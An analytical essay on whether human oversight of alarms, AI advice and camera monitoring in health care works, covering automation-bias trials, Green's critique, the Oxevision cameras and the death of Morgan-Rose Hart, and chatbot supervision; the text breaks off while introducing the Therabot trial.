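Most research on alarm fatigue comes from intensive care, where monitors are far noisier than a bedroom sensor. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, over 80% of which need no action. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites fewer alarms, 150 to 400 per patient per day, but a higher share of false alarms, between 86% and 99.5%. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the mean fatigue score was 27.6 among nurses who said that under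 30% of their alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who said that over 70% needed none. The nurses reported both their fatigue and their false alarms themselves, so tired nurses may simply have remembered more false alarms.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated hospital unit with three mannequins. One mannequin was connected to a monitor, and participants also had to phone the pharmacy, enter a blood result and give pain medicine. Half worked with the monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half had settings adapted to the patient, which removed seven alarms that needed no action and kept all eight that did. Participants responded to 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7%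 under the adapted ones. The share of wrong responses fell from 9.5% to 2.6%.

Those percentages combine important and unimportant alarms, so they don't show how many of the eight important ones participants missed. Still, the experiment supports removing useless alarms before telling staff to try harder. Instruction seems to achieve less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and to 53.06% afterwards. Ineffective responses included silencing an alarm without finding its cause.

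### When the advice is wrong

A carer who doubts an alert can go and look, but someone who approves a system's proposals has to judge whether each proposal is right. Automation bias can lead the approver to follow wrong advice without checking it, or to do nothing because the system hasn't flagged a problem.

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested a task close to night monitoring. Participants monitored patients remotely and judged who was about to need urgent care, with the help of AI predictions and, in some versions, explanations. According to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary from AONL, the American nursing leaders' organisation, the participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%,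 but performance fell sharply when a prediction was wrong. With so few licensed nurses, the experiment is better evidence about beginners than about experienced staff.

Doctors are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 physicians in the trial worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some suggestions into which the researchers had put clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians exposed to the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though everyone had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether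 flawed advice is worse than none.

In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. Such a warning also depends on the other models detecting the error, which they may not do if they share the same weakness.

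Experience gives staff some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

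In that experiment, the researchers chose how often the AI was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the errors were the model's own. Readers had AI help in 5,264 observations, and the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 observations (0.2%), the trial recorded harm from a reader adopting a wrong prediction. The total harm was reassuringly low because the model was usually right, but the results are less reassuring about the readers as a safeguard. If all 12 came from the 120 wrong predictions, as the definition implies, about one wrong prediction in ten led a reader into an error, so a model that was wrong more often could cause much more harm with the same readers.

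Ordinary clinical work may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the appointment with notes on patients who hadn't. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the specialists don't seem to have copied the chatbot's conclusions. The trial didn't plant any dangerous mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the specialists would have noticed one.

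*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is hard to check. A carer at a desk may have to walk to the far end of the building to check a proposal properly. If the software proposes skipping eight visits so that residents can sleep, she can approve the proposal in a few seconds, but finding out whether she should may take twenty minutes. A home that wants her to check has to include that time in the rota.

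She could also write down which residents she is worried about before she sees the software's proposals. In some experiments, people used AI advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Explanations are a less reliable remedy, because they can make people trust wrong advice more.

### Green's objection

If people are this bad at catching a machine's mistakes, a rule that requires human oversight may do harm by making everyone feel safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes this argument from a survey of 41 policy documents on algorithms that governments use, for example to advise judges or investigate families. Green found that some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, but an agency can get around that restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Others rely on people to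 override the algorithm at their discretion. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" human involvement, but none of these defines the term.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for instance, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number in detention. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. It is also odd for an agency to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff do, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

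Green's second objection is that oversight leads officials to accept faulty systems. They approve an algorithm they wouldn't let decide alone because a human will check its decisions, although the human can't reliably do so. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was checking. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs so many overrides.

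A carer who gets a fall alert can open the door and see whether anyone is on the floor, whereas a judge in Green's examples who detains a defendant never finds out what he would have done if released. Green's evidence about poor judgement therefore applies more to software that scores risks or proposes changes to care than to alerts that staff can quickly check. It also applies when a sensor gives no alert, because nothing then prompts the carer to look.

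His point about blame applies to any of these systems. A home can tell an inspector that a nurse oversees all thirty rooms, and leave her to do it alone. If a resident dies while she is in another room, the home can discipline her for responding late, even though the manager who wrote the rota made the delay likely. On the assumptions above, she would take more than three minutes to become free for most alerts.

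Green adds that even perfect oversight would make it harder to object to a system that is unjust for other reasons. Even if the night sensor and its staff never missed a fall, residents might still have nobody to talk to between supper and breakfast, and a relative who complained would be told that the residents were safe.

### The reply that oversight can be designed

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but has no means of doing so. But they think organisations can design oversight properly and evaluate it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. Besides the person who responds in real time, they would have some people look for patterns over days or weeks and others check compliance with the rules. In a care home, the night carer might answer a false alert, and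 a manager who sees forty false alerts from the same room might have the sensor moved.

Their four case studies tested whether the template helped people think through the oversight, not whether anyone came to less harm, so they don't settle the matter. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise groups the factors that help or hinder an overseer into the technology's design, the individual and her surroundings. Such lists can help a provider find weaknesses but can't show that its staff will catch a mistake.

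Other researchers treat oversight as a job that someone has to be able to do well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people who study oversight have neglected how the work is organised. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who oversaw an AI system for three months. The researchers changed the tutors' interface for the last weeks to see what a new design could improve. The study treats badly designed work as one way oversight fails. For example, an overseer may feel useless if the system is so accurate that she has almost nothing to contribute. A night carer who only watches a quiet screen is in a similar position, and she might stay more alert if she also spent time with residents who were awake.

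Green considers whether oversight could improve an open empirical question, and he wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. He and his critics disagree about what to assume until there is evidence. Green would assume that oversight doesn't work.

For care, that seems right when the system replaces a person. If a home stops its night rounds and the oversight fails, the residents lose the protection they had. It is less obviously right when the system adds to existing care, as the blood pressure cuff does for a patient at home. If nobody reads the cuff's measurements, he is roughly as well protected as before, unless he has stopped calling the clinic because he thinks someone is reading them.

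### Testing people and equipment together

Green would begin with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, repeat them with the professionals who will use the system, and keep monitoring after it is adopted. A care home can do something similar on a small scale by practising in an empty room, then holding drills with the night staff, and then running the sensor for some weeks while carers continue their rounds. Carers may then find residents on the floor whom the sensor missed, before anyone depends on the sensor alone.

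Testing the staff and the equipment together matters. Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that safety depends on what people and machine can do jointly, according to Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Their laboratory developed a programme for this kind of testing, called Joint Activity Testing. In the thirty-room example, a test of the sensor alone would give 95%, but a test of the one-carer arrangement would give 40%.

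A care home might start a drill by having a volunteer lie on the floor of an unoccupied room at four in the morning. It should record when the alert sounds, when a carer decides to go and when she arrives, because the delay at each stage has a different remedy. It should also unplug a sensor to see whether anyone notices, switch off the network, and hold a drill while one carer is busy with a resident who can't be left.

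A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff respond reliably to alerts. If staff ignore one alert in ten, they will still pass ten drills in a row 35% of the time. They would pass thirty in a row only about 4% of the time, so thirty straight passes would be fairly good evidence that they ignore fewer than one alert in ten. The drills have to be unannounced, or they will measure how staff behave when they know the manager is watching.

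Approval before action needs a different test. The home can mix proposals it knows are wrong with the real ones and count how many the overseer rejects, as long as the software can't carry out the wrong ones if she approves them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in training. It also says that overriding the system should not harm anyone's career when the employer measures how much work people get through. A nurse whose manager ranks staff by how many proposals they clear each hour has a good reason to decide without opening the patient's notes.

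Even with these tests, the home should record what happens to residents. It should count falls, injuries and residents found late, including emergencies that never produced an alert. Staff will learn of some of those only by visiting rooms without being alerted, so a few such visits each night are worth keeping.

### Signs that the oversight is only nominal

Oversight that passes its initial tests can exist mainly on paper a few months later. One sign is that staff reset alerts without visiting the resident. This was an issue in the death of Morgan-Rose Hart, a young patient on an English mental health ward with camera monitoring. A manager can check for it by comparing how quickly staff clear alerts with how long it takes to walk to the room. If the room is a minute from the desk and staff often clear its alerts within twenty seconds, they probably aren't going there. But a carer may already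 be with the resident when an alert sounds, so the manager should ask staff about quick resets before drawing conclusions, and ask how many alerts they had that night.

If nobody ever overrides the system, it may be very good or the overseer may have stopped checking. At the lung pathology model's error rate of 2.3%, an overseer who approved all of 400 proposals would let about nine mistakes through. Setting her a target for overrides wouldn't help, since she could meet it by rejecting good proposals. The home would learn more by planting wrong proposals and checking whether she rejects them.

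A home may have nobody spare to send to an alert. Its rota might list two carers on nights, but one of them also gives out the medicines, answers the front door and covers the floor above. One carer then covers the thirty rooms for much of the night, and alerts go unanswered for nine minutes on average instead of thirty seconds. A manager can check this by choosing a few ordinary nights and asking who could have gone if a second alert had sounded at three in the morning. If often nobody could have gone, the home needs another carer on that shift before it can rely on the alerts.

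## Cameras and sensors in place of bedside checks

Staff on a psychiatric ward check on every patient at set intervals, day and night. They do this to make sure the patient is safe, and if she is awake, they can also talk to her. Since 2017, some English wards have had bedroom cameras that can measure a patient's pulse without anyone opening the door. Hospitals said they would use the cameras in addition to these visits, but on at least one ward, staff came to use them instead.

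### What the camera shows and what it misses

The camera system, Oxevision, is made by LIO Health (formerly Oxehealth), and some hospitals call it LIO. An infrared-sensitive camera films the bedroom around the clock, though a nurse may look for only a few seconds in an hour. Software works out from the video where the patient is and alerts staff if, for example, she has been in the bathroom too long. A nurse can also measure her pulse and breathing rate through the camera, with a brief view of the room. Williamson (2026), in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, reports that the live video is clear enough to identify the patient and that staff can open it at any time on handheld and wall monitors.

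Taking a reading is like a video check, except that nobody speaks to the patient. A ward can take readings, respond to alerts and still visit every patient on schedule.

The camera can't take a reading while the patient is in the bathroom. The software can report that she is in there, but not what she is doing. Even in the bedroom, staff can learn little about her state of mind from a normal pulse, since someone lying still and thinking about suicide may have the same pulse as someone dozing.

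A reading or an alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* describes a 2021 safety report by North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT). The report listed the risk that a patient would be in a dangerous location and staff would not respond. The trust rated this risk acceptable, along with the risks of wrong data on the screen and of patients tampering with the sensor.

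NELFT instructed staff to continue required observations as before and described the camera as a "safety net" between them. The regulator's review of the research, CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews. It found marketing material from only one supplier, which also presented the technology as an addition to care by staff. But the review warned that staff might rely on the technology too much.

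### The death of Morgan-Rose Hart

In the summer of 2022, Morgan-Rose Hart, an autistic 18-year-old, was detained on Chelmer ward, an Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust ward in Harlow. Staff watched her constantly at first because she was at high risk of harming herself. Within three weeks, they had reduced this to hourly checks.

*Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), the coroner's report to the trust, describes what happened on 6 July. Staff last checked on Hart in person at 14:06. They missed the next hourly check and falsified later entries in the observation record. Oxevision raised an alert when a patient had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, and ward procedure then required staff to check on the patient in person. At 15:31, someone reset Hart's alert without checking on her.

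Staff tried several times to take her pulse and breathing rate through the system, but couldn't because she was in the bathroom, out of sight. The amber tile on the screen showed that she was there, but nobody went to check on her. Staff found her unresponsive on the bathroom floor at 16:20, about 50 minutes after the reset and two hours and 14 minutes after the last in-person check. She died six days later.

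The inquest jury concluded that she died by misadventure and that neglect contributed. It also found that ward staff carried out observations mainly through Oxevision. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an account from her mother's barristers, this broke the trust's policy, and most ward staff had no training in the system. The trust never established who had reset the alert, partly because staff borrowed each other's security passes. Hayes was concerned that some staff might still be using the camera instead of observing patients face to face, and that the trust had not explained how it would make sure staff answered bathroom alerts.

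A nurse who answered the alert could have reached Hart within minutes, sooner than the hourly round. Rounds done exactly on time would have reached Hart at about 15:06 and 16:06. The second would have come 35 minutes after the reset, quite possibly too late. The equipment had detected that Hart was in the bathroom, but the ward had no reliable way of getting someone to the door.

The missed visit at about 15:06 may also have mattered because a nurse who sat with Hart for ten minutes might have noticed that something was wrong. A pulse reading could not have shown that, even if taken on time. Several things upset Hart that day, including a delivery of flowers meant for someone else, and staff did not try to find out whether she was all right. The jury heard that she tended to hide her distress and found that she felt staff had no time for her.

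### Other deaths, and the different counts

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died by suicide in 2021. UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards*, which relays a Guardian report, says that staff had silenced an Oxevision alarm. Her family's barrister argues that improper use of the system contributed significantly to harm and, in some cases, to patients' deaths. This is the families' claim, not a finding. The silenced alarm is evidence that a safeguard failed, but it does not establish what would have happened if someone had answered it.

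Sophie Alderman, who was 27, killed herself in August 2022 while a patient at Rochford Hospital in Essex. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined* reports that her mother believes the Oxevision camera system was unsafe and worsened her daughter's paranoia. Alderman was afraid of being spied on, and her mother says there was no clear record that she had understood or agreed to the camera. If her mother is right, the camera harmed Alderman even when it was working as intended, and better training in answering alerts would not have prevented that harm.

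After another patient died in March 2023, an NHS trust dismissed three people. In Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*, the trust said it had never intended the technology to replace the responsibilities of staff.

The published counts of deaths differ because they measure different things. In January 2026, Williamson wrote of at least four inpatient deaths in the UK linked to the system, a count that depends on who made the link. In October, the Inquiry heard that five patients at the Essex trust alone had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while Oxevision was monitoring them, a count that can include deaths unrelated to the camera. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* rightly notes that the five deaths don't establish that Oxevision caused them. The figure of more than 2,000 deaths, which often appears in the same news stories, covers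 everyone whose death the Inquiry is examining, and most of those deaths have no known connection with cameras.

Reports also differ on how widely hospitals use the system. LBC says half of England's mental health trusts have used it, while UA.News says it is in about half of psychiatric units. These are different claims, because a trust may run dozens of wards. South London and Maudsley had Oxevision in one seclusion room and a single-patient unit and no longer uses it, but would still count as a trust that has used it. So even if half of trusts have used the system, far fewer than half of the country's psychiatric bedrooms may have cameras.

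### Whether the cameras make wards safer

LIO Health says Oxevision has helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which a patient could otherwise have come to serious harm. An alert may well have saved some of those patients' lives. But the figure doesn't show how many of them a nurse would have found anyway, or how many patients came to harm without an alert. To estimate the system's effect, researchers have to compare wards with cameras to similar wards without them.

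NHS England commissioned a review of nine studies of Oxevision from the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The review that NHS England cites in its principles for these wards found that existing research did not support such technology. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), the public inquiry into mental health deaths in Essex, then asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess 45 papers. They said in evidence on 23 July that they knew of no randomised trial of Oxevision on mental health wards and had found "only limited and cautious support" for using it there.

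The first study they discussed is typical of the problem. Researchers compared assaults on a 12-bedroom male intensive care ward in the year before and the year after installation. They counted fewer assaults afterwards and fewer uses of rapid tranquillisation, which means sedating a patient who is violent or very agitated. But the fall in assaults inside bedrooms, where the cameras were, was not statistically significant. The study covered 31 patients, and other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two years. Two of its authors worked for Oxehealth. Donnelly said that many good studies involve a company's employees, but that readers should look for safeguards, such as an analysis plan published before the researchers see the data.

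A 2024 study led by Ndebele has had more influence. It compared a male and a female ward that had cameras with wards that didn't, and reported that self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% relative to the comparison wards. On the camera wards, self-harm fell by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. The rest of the 44% came from an increase in self-harm on the comparison wards.

The two percentages imply that self-harm rose by about 39% on the comparison wards. If both groups of wards started with a rate of 100, the camera wards fell to 78, which is 44% below a rate of about 139 (78/0.56). The 44% figure therefore assumes that self-harm would also have risen by about 39% on the camera wards without cameras, though nobody knows why it rose on the comparison wards.

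Critics led by Chua argued that the 44% figure exaggerates the benefit, and the statisticians thought this fair. But comparison wards are meant to correct for a general trend. As Donnelly said, a 22% fall would be much more impressive if self-harm had risen across many wards without cameras. With so few wards, one or two patients could account for the rise on those without cameras. The CQC's review took most of its evidence on self-harm from a single study with the same 44% result, so a busy manager could easily mistake a fragile estimate from two wards for a general finding.

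The largest analysis, by Kekic and colleagues in 2026, pools incident reports from six mental health trusts. It extends a 2023 paper that a journal retracted. Some of that paper's authors worked for Oxehealth and had listed it as their affiliation, but not in the section on conflicts of interest. The peer reviewers didn't know, because they saw the paper without names or affiliations. Kekic disagrees with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The missing declaration is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the numbers were wrong.

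Christodoulou worried that wards can differ too much for a pooled average to mean anything. Pooling also doesn't remove an error that all the studies share. For instance, if hospitals tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, the following year will probably look better on every ward, with or without cameras.

Stop Oxevision, a campaign group whose members have experience of psychiatric care, lists a critique of the meta-analysis on its website. According to the critique's title, the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association with four of its five measures of safety. This doesn't prove that Oxevision has no effect on those four, because a real effect can be too small for a study to detect. But one significant result out of five is weak evidence. If the cameras had no effect and the five measures were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least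 one would pass the usual 5% test (1 − 0.95⁵).

Donnelly told the Lampard Inquiry that a randomised trial would be possible. Researchers could randomly assign patients, rooms or wards, but they would first have to decide whether staff could make fewer in-person visits to patients with cameras. The most useful trial would probably have three groups: one with ordinary visits, one with the same visits plus cameras, and one with cameras and fewer visits. A benefit in the second group would support adding cameras to ordinary visits, which is how hospitals say they intend to use them. Only the third group would show whether cameras can safely replace some visits.

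### The argument at the Lampard Inquiry

The Lampard Inquiry covers deaths between 2000 and 2023, and its chair, Kate Lampard, can make recommendations before her final report. In December 2025, bereaved families and Stop Oxevision asked her to recommend that the Essex trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms within three months. She replied that she wanted more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought it appropriate and necessary.

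In October 2025, Laura Cozens, LIO Health's head of patient safety, said that the system had helped to prevent serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and that it saved staff time on paperwork. She accepted that it might not suit everyone and, according to Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026), that filming a patient 24 hours a day could be a very significant invasion of privacy. A year later, she argued that the evidence shouldn't be read as proof that Oxevision is ineffective, unsafe or without benefit.

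Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked Lampard on 20 October 2026 to recommend suspending the system and making lifesaving training mandatory for mental health staff. He said that staff, patients and managers were confused about the rules for using the system, and that remote monitoring had too often replaced visits in which staff could have helped patients. Brenda Campbell, a barrister for other families, asked for an end to the system's use in bedrooms and on wards throughout England. She said that cameras had done most harm to detained, traumatised and neurodivergent patients, and that no regulator had accepted responsibility for the cameras.

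Cozens is right that weak studies don't prove a product useless. But a hospital has to decide what to do in the meantime, and a patient who objects to the camera can fairly ask for better evidence than this before a hospital films her in bed. The company also reasonably points out that staff who silence alarms or invent observations are breaking the rules, and that bad practice was a problem on wards long before cameras. The families' best reply is that a camera makes it much easier to skip bedside checks. A hospital that buys the system has to expect that a nurse responsible for fifteen patients will be tempted to take a pulse from the office instead of walking to the bedside, especially when the shift is short of staff.

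Stopping the system suddenly could also do harm. If a ward has come to depend on bathroom alerts and switches them off without adding visits, a patient in trouble will wait longer for help. This may be why the Essex trust was asked in December to halt its use of the system "safely" over three months. A ward would have to restore the visits, and the staff to make them, before removing its cameras.

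At the start of October, Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reported that Lampard would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". She doesn't appear to have made any by 4 December.

Campaigners say they have been doing the regulators' work. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) says that the group's review led NHS England to refer ten trusts to the CQC, and includes a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months of unpaid work. According to UA.News, the information commissioner has opened an investigation into data protection concerns about Oxevision.

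### What hospitals decided for themselves

Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that the health ombudsman ordered the Essex trust in March 2026 to compensate a patient, Miss B, for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her care. After the complaint, the trust considered pausing the system altogether, but decided instead to keep each camera off unless the patient gives informed consent.

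Other trusts have reached quite different conclusions about where to use cameras and whose agreement they need.

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Whether the patient can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of its 26 mental health wards | Yes, unless she lacks capacity and staff judge the camera to be in her best interests; further exceptions in seclusion |
| NELFT | Seclusion rooms and places of safety, after ending its use on most wards | No fixed right; the camera is on by default |
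| East London | Seclusion areas only, across 13 wards | Only if clinicians agree |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Staff did not seek consent when it was in use |

NELFT's decision is the most informative, because the trust had already put cameras in bedrooms across many wards and was considering a new four-year contract. Its internal review in July 2025 found too little evidence that Oxevision achieved what the trust had bought it for, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed and free from pressure. The review recommended removing the system from all bedrooms and then, in stages, from seclusion rooms. A further paper in January 2026 advised keeping it in seclusion rooms, and the trust did so.

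The trust treated seclusion differently because a secluded patient may be violent, and a nurse who enters to take his pulse may get hurt or have to restrain him. The camera lets her take it without going in. But a secluded patient is also the least able to refuse the camera, and he may be frightened and alone. Although a pulse reading addresses the risk that he will collapse, it gives him no company, so the camera doesn't justify staff spending less time talking to him through the door.

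Oxford Health had more encouraging results. Its 2024 benefits report found that feedback from patients and staff was generally positive, although the trust couldn't measure everything because it had lost some clinical computer systems. Since it first installed the cameras, the trust has used them only for patients who opt in. That may partly explain the difference from Essex, since patients who have chosen a camera are likely to mind it less. A hospital that wants similar results would also have to let patients opt in.

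### Looking in on older people, and watching for falls

The case for cameras is stronger when the visit they replace would wake someone up or require a long drive. In parts of the Nordic countries, older people who live at home can have a camera instead of a night visit. A carer at a desk looks briefly into the bedroom at agreed times and sends a colleague if the bed is empty or something seems wrong. This is still a human check, although the carer doesn't speak if the person is asleep. Some services use sensors instead, and a carer looks only after an alert.

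Suppose a night carer looks after eight people, and each visit takes 20 minutes including the drive. A full round takes two hours and 40 minutes, so someone who falls at a random moment waits 80 minutes on average for the next visit. With cameras, the carer can check each person in two minutes and look in on all eight every hour. Someone who falls then waits 30 minutes on average to be seen, plus perhaps 15 minutes for a carer to drive over, or 45 minutes in total. These figures are invented to illustrate how the benefit depends on how soon a carer can get there. If the local authority responds to the shorter rounds by cutting the number of cars at night, and the drive becomes an hour, the average wait rises to 90 minutes, which is longer than before the cameras.

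Hospitals face a similar choice with patients who are likely to fall. A sitter, a staff member who stays at the bedside, can steady a patient who tries to stand. Some hospitals instead have one person watch a dozen or so patients on screens, speak to those who start to get up through a loudspeaker, and call a nurse if they continue. If a patient takes 20 seconds to get out of bed and the nearest nurse needs a minute to arrive, preventing a fall depends on the patient responding to the voice. Video may therefore work for a patient who forgets he isn't supposed to get up but will lie down again if asked. It will work less well for a patient with delirium who can't tell where the voice is coming from and gets out of bed to look for it.

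A study by Wright and Singh, which the statisticians discussed at the Lampard Inquiry, followed two dementia wards for 12 months before they had Oxevision and 22 months afterwards. Wright and Singh reported fewer falls in bedrooms at night and fewer trips to accident and emergency departments. Hours of enhanced one-to-one observation fell by 71%, but the hospital changed its policy during the study, so the researchers didn't analyse this figure further. The study covered two wards in one hospital and had no comparison group, so it is only an early sign that the cameras may prevent falls.

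Even if the 71% figure were reliable, it wouldn't show whether patients were better off. Cutting an hour of observation might spare a nurse from sitting in a dark room watching someone sleep, or it might leave a confused patient alone.

Better sleep is one of the main reasons hospitals give for using cameras at night. When Oxford Health planned its first trial of Oxevision, it noted that observations could disturb patients' sleep and damage their relationship with staff. The CQC's review lists undisturbed sleep among the expected benefits but gives no figures. A ward could measure the effect on sleep quite easily by counting how often patients wake at night, with and without bedside checks, and asking them in the morning how they slept.

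### A sleeping patient and a suicidal one

Suppose a man on a psychiatric ward is recovering from depression and no longer has thoughts of suicide. A nurse opens his door every hour at night, and the light from the corridor wakes him. He has the capacity to decide about a camera, knows what it films and who can see it, and asks the ward to use it between midnight and six. The nurses want to know that he is in bed and breathing. He isn't trying to hide anything from them and doesn't want to talk at three in the morning, so the camera can serve most of the purpose of the visit, and he sleeps better.

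The ward would still need a nurse who is nearby and free to respond, and it might keep one quiet visit in the middle of the night in case the system has failed. If he has just started a sedative that can slow his breathing, staff should probably visit more often for the first few nights. With these precautions, replacing most of the visits seems reasonable, and the nurses can resume them if he changes his mind.

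A patient at risk of suicide differs from him in ways that better software wouldn't fully make up for. She may not want staff to know what she is thinking, and she may learn where the camera can't see and how long she can stay there before an alert sounds. Each hour the man sleeps is evidence that the camera suits him, but an uneventful hour may reveal nothing about her. If she is awake, the nurse's visit is part of her treatment, because talking to someone who has time for her may make her feel less desperate. The nurse can also notice that she has stopped eating, or is unusually cheerful after a bad week, and ask her about it.

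The ward also can't rely on cameras and sensors to detect a suicide attempt in time. An alert that sounds after three minutes may leave a nurse only a few more to notice it, stop what she is doing and reach the room. If staff are busy or have got used to false alarms, she can arrive too late. A sleeping patient whose camera fails will usually be all right until the next visit, but the same failure may be fatal for someone in immediate danger. This is why wards keep a member of staff with some patients all the time.

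A suicidal patient might still have a camera in addition to visits, since an alert could bring help between them. She may benefit more than the man who is sleeping well, but the camera could also make her worse. The CQC's review cites patients' accounts suggesting that the technology could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it takes, and a nursing expert told the Inquiry that cameras could intensify paranoia. Staff would have to ask her about this and keep asking, without making her agreement to the camera a condition of leave or discharge.

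The same person can be in both situations within a week. If the man who asked for the camera gets bad news and starts to talk about death, his earlier consent is no longer a good reason to keep staff from visiting. At handover, his nurse should tell the night shift to resume the visits that evening, and someone should sit down with him before he goes to bed.

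## Therapy and follow-up conversations conducted by AI

When a patient on a ward talks about death, a nurse can sit down with him. If he types the same words into a therapy app at home, software answers within seconds, and staff may read the exchange a minute later, days later or never. A company could fairly call the app supervised if staff read the exchange days later, but that would be too late to get him help that night.

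### Who reads the conversation, and when

Often nobody monitors the conversations people have with mental health chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that only a few studies maintained human oversight while people were using the chatbot. Most of the others reported no human monitoring. Among the exceptions, trained counsellors supervised the chatbot VCounselor in real time, and moderators for the chatbots Clare and Emohaa monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content.

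Staff supervision of medical chatbots varies just as much. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements, including one at the company Alan Health, where a physician has to rate each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* describes a study with looser supervision, in which staff read the conversations two or three times a week.

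| System | Subject | Overseer | When | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrailed AMIE | Symptoms and medical history | Physician | After the chat, before the patient gets advice | Edit, approve or withhold the advice |
| AMIE in a Boston clinic | Symptoms and possible diagnoses | Physician | Throughout the chat | Interrupt, correct or stop it |
| Therabot | Depression, anxiety, eating disorders | Research staff | After each reply has gone out | Contact the user |
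| Mo | Medical advice | Physician | Within 15 minutes of each reply | Rate the reply |
| Dora | Recovery from cataract surgery | Clinician | After the call | Decide whether the patient needs more care |
| Smoking chatbot | Giving up smoking | Research staff | Two or three times a week | Find harmful replies the user has already read |

Only the physician behind guardrailed AMIE is meant to see advice before the patient does.

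### Therabot and the staff behind it

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a text chatbot that delivers a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

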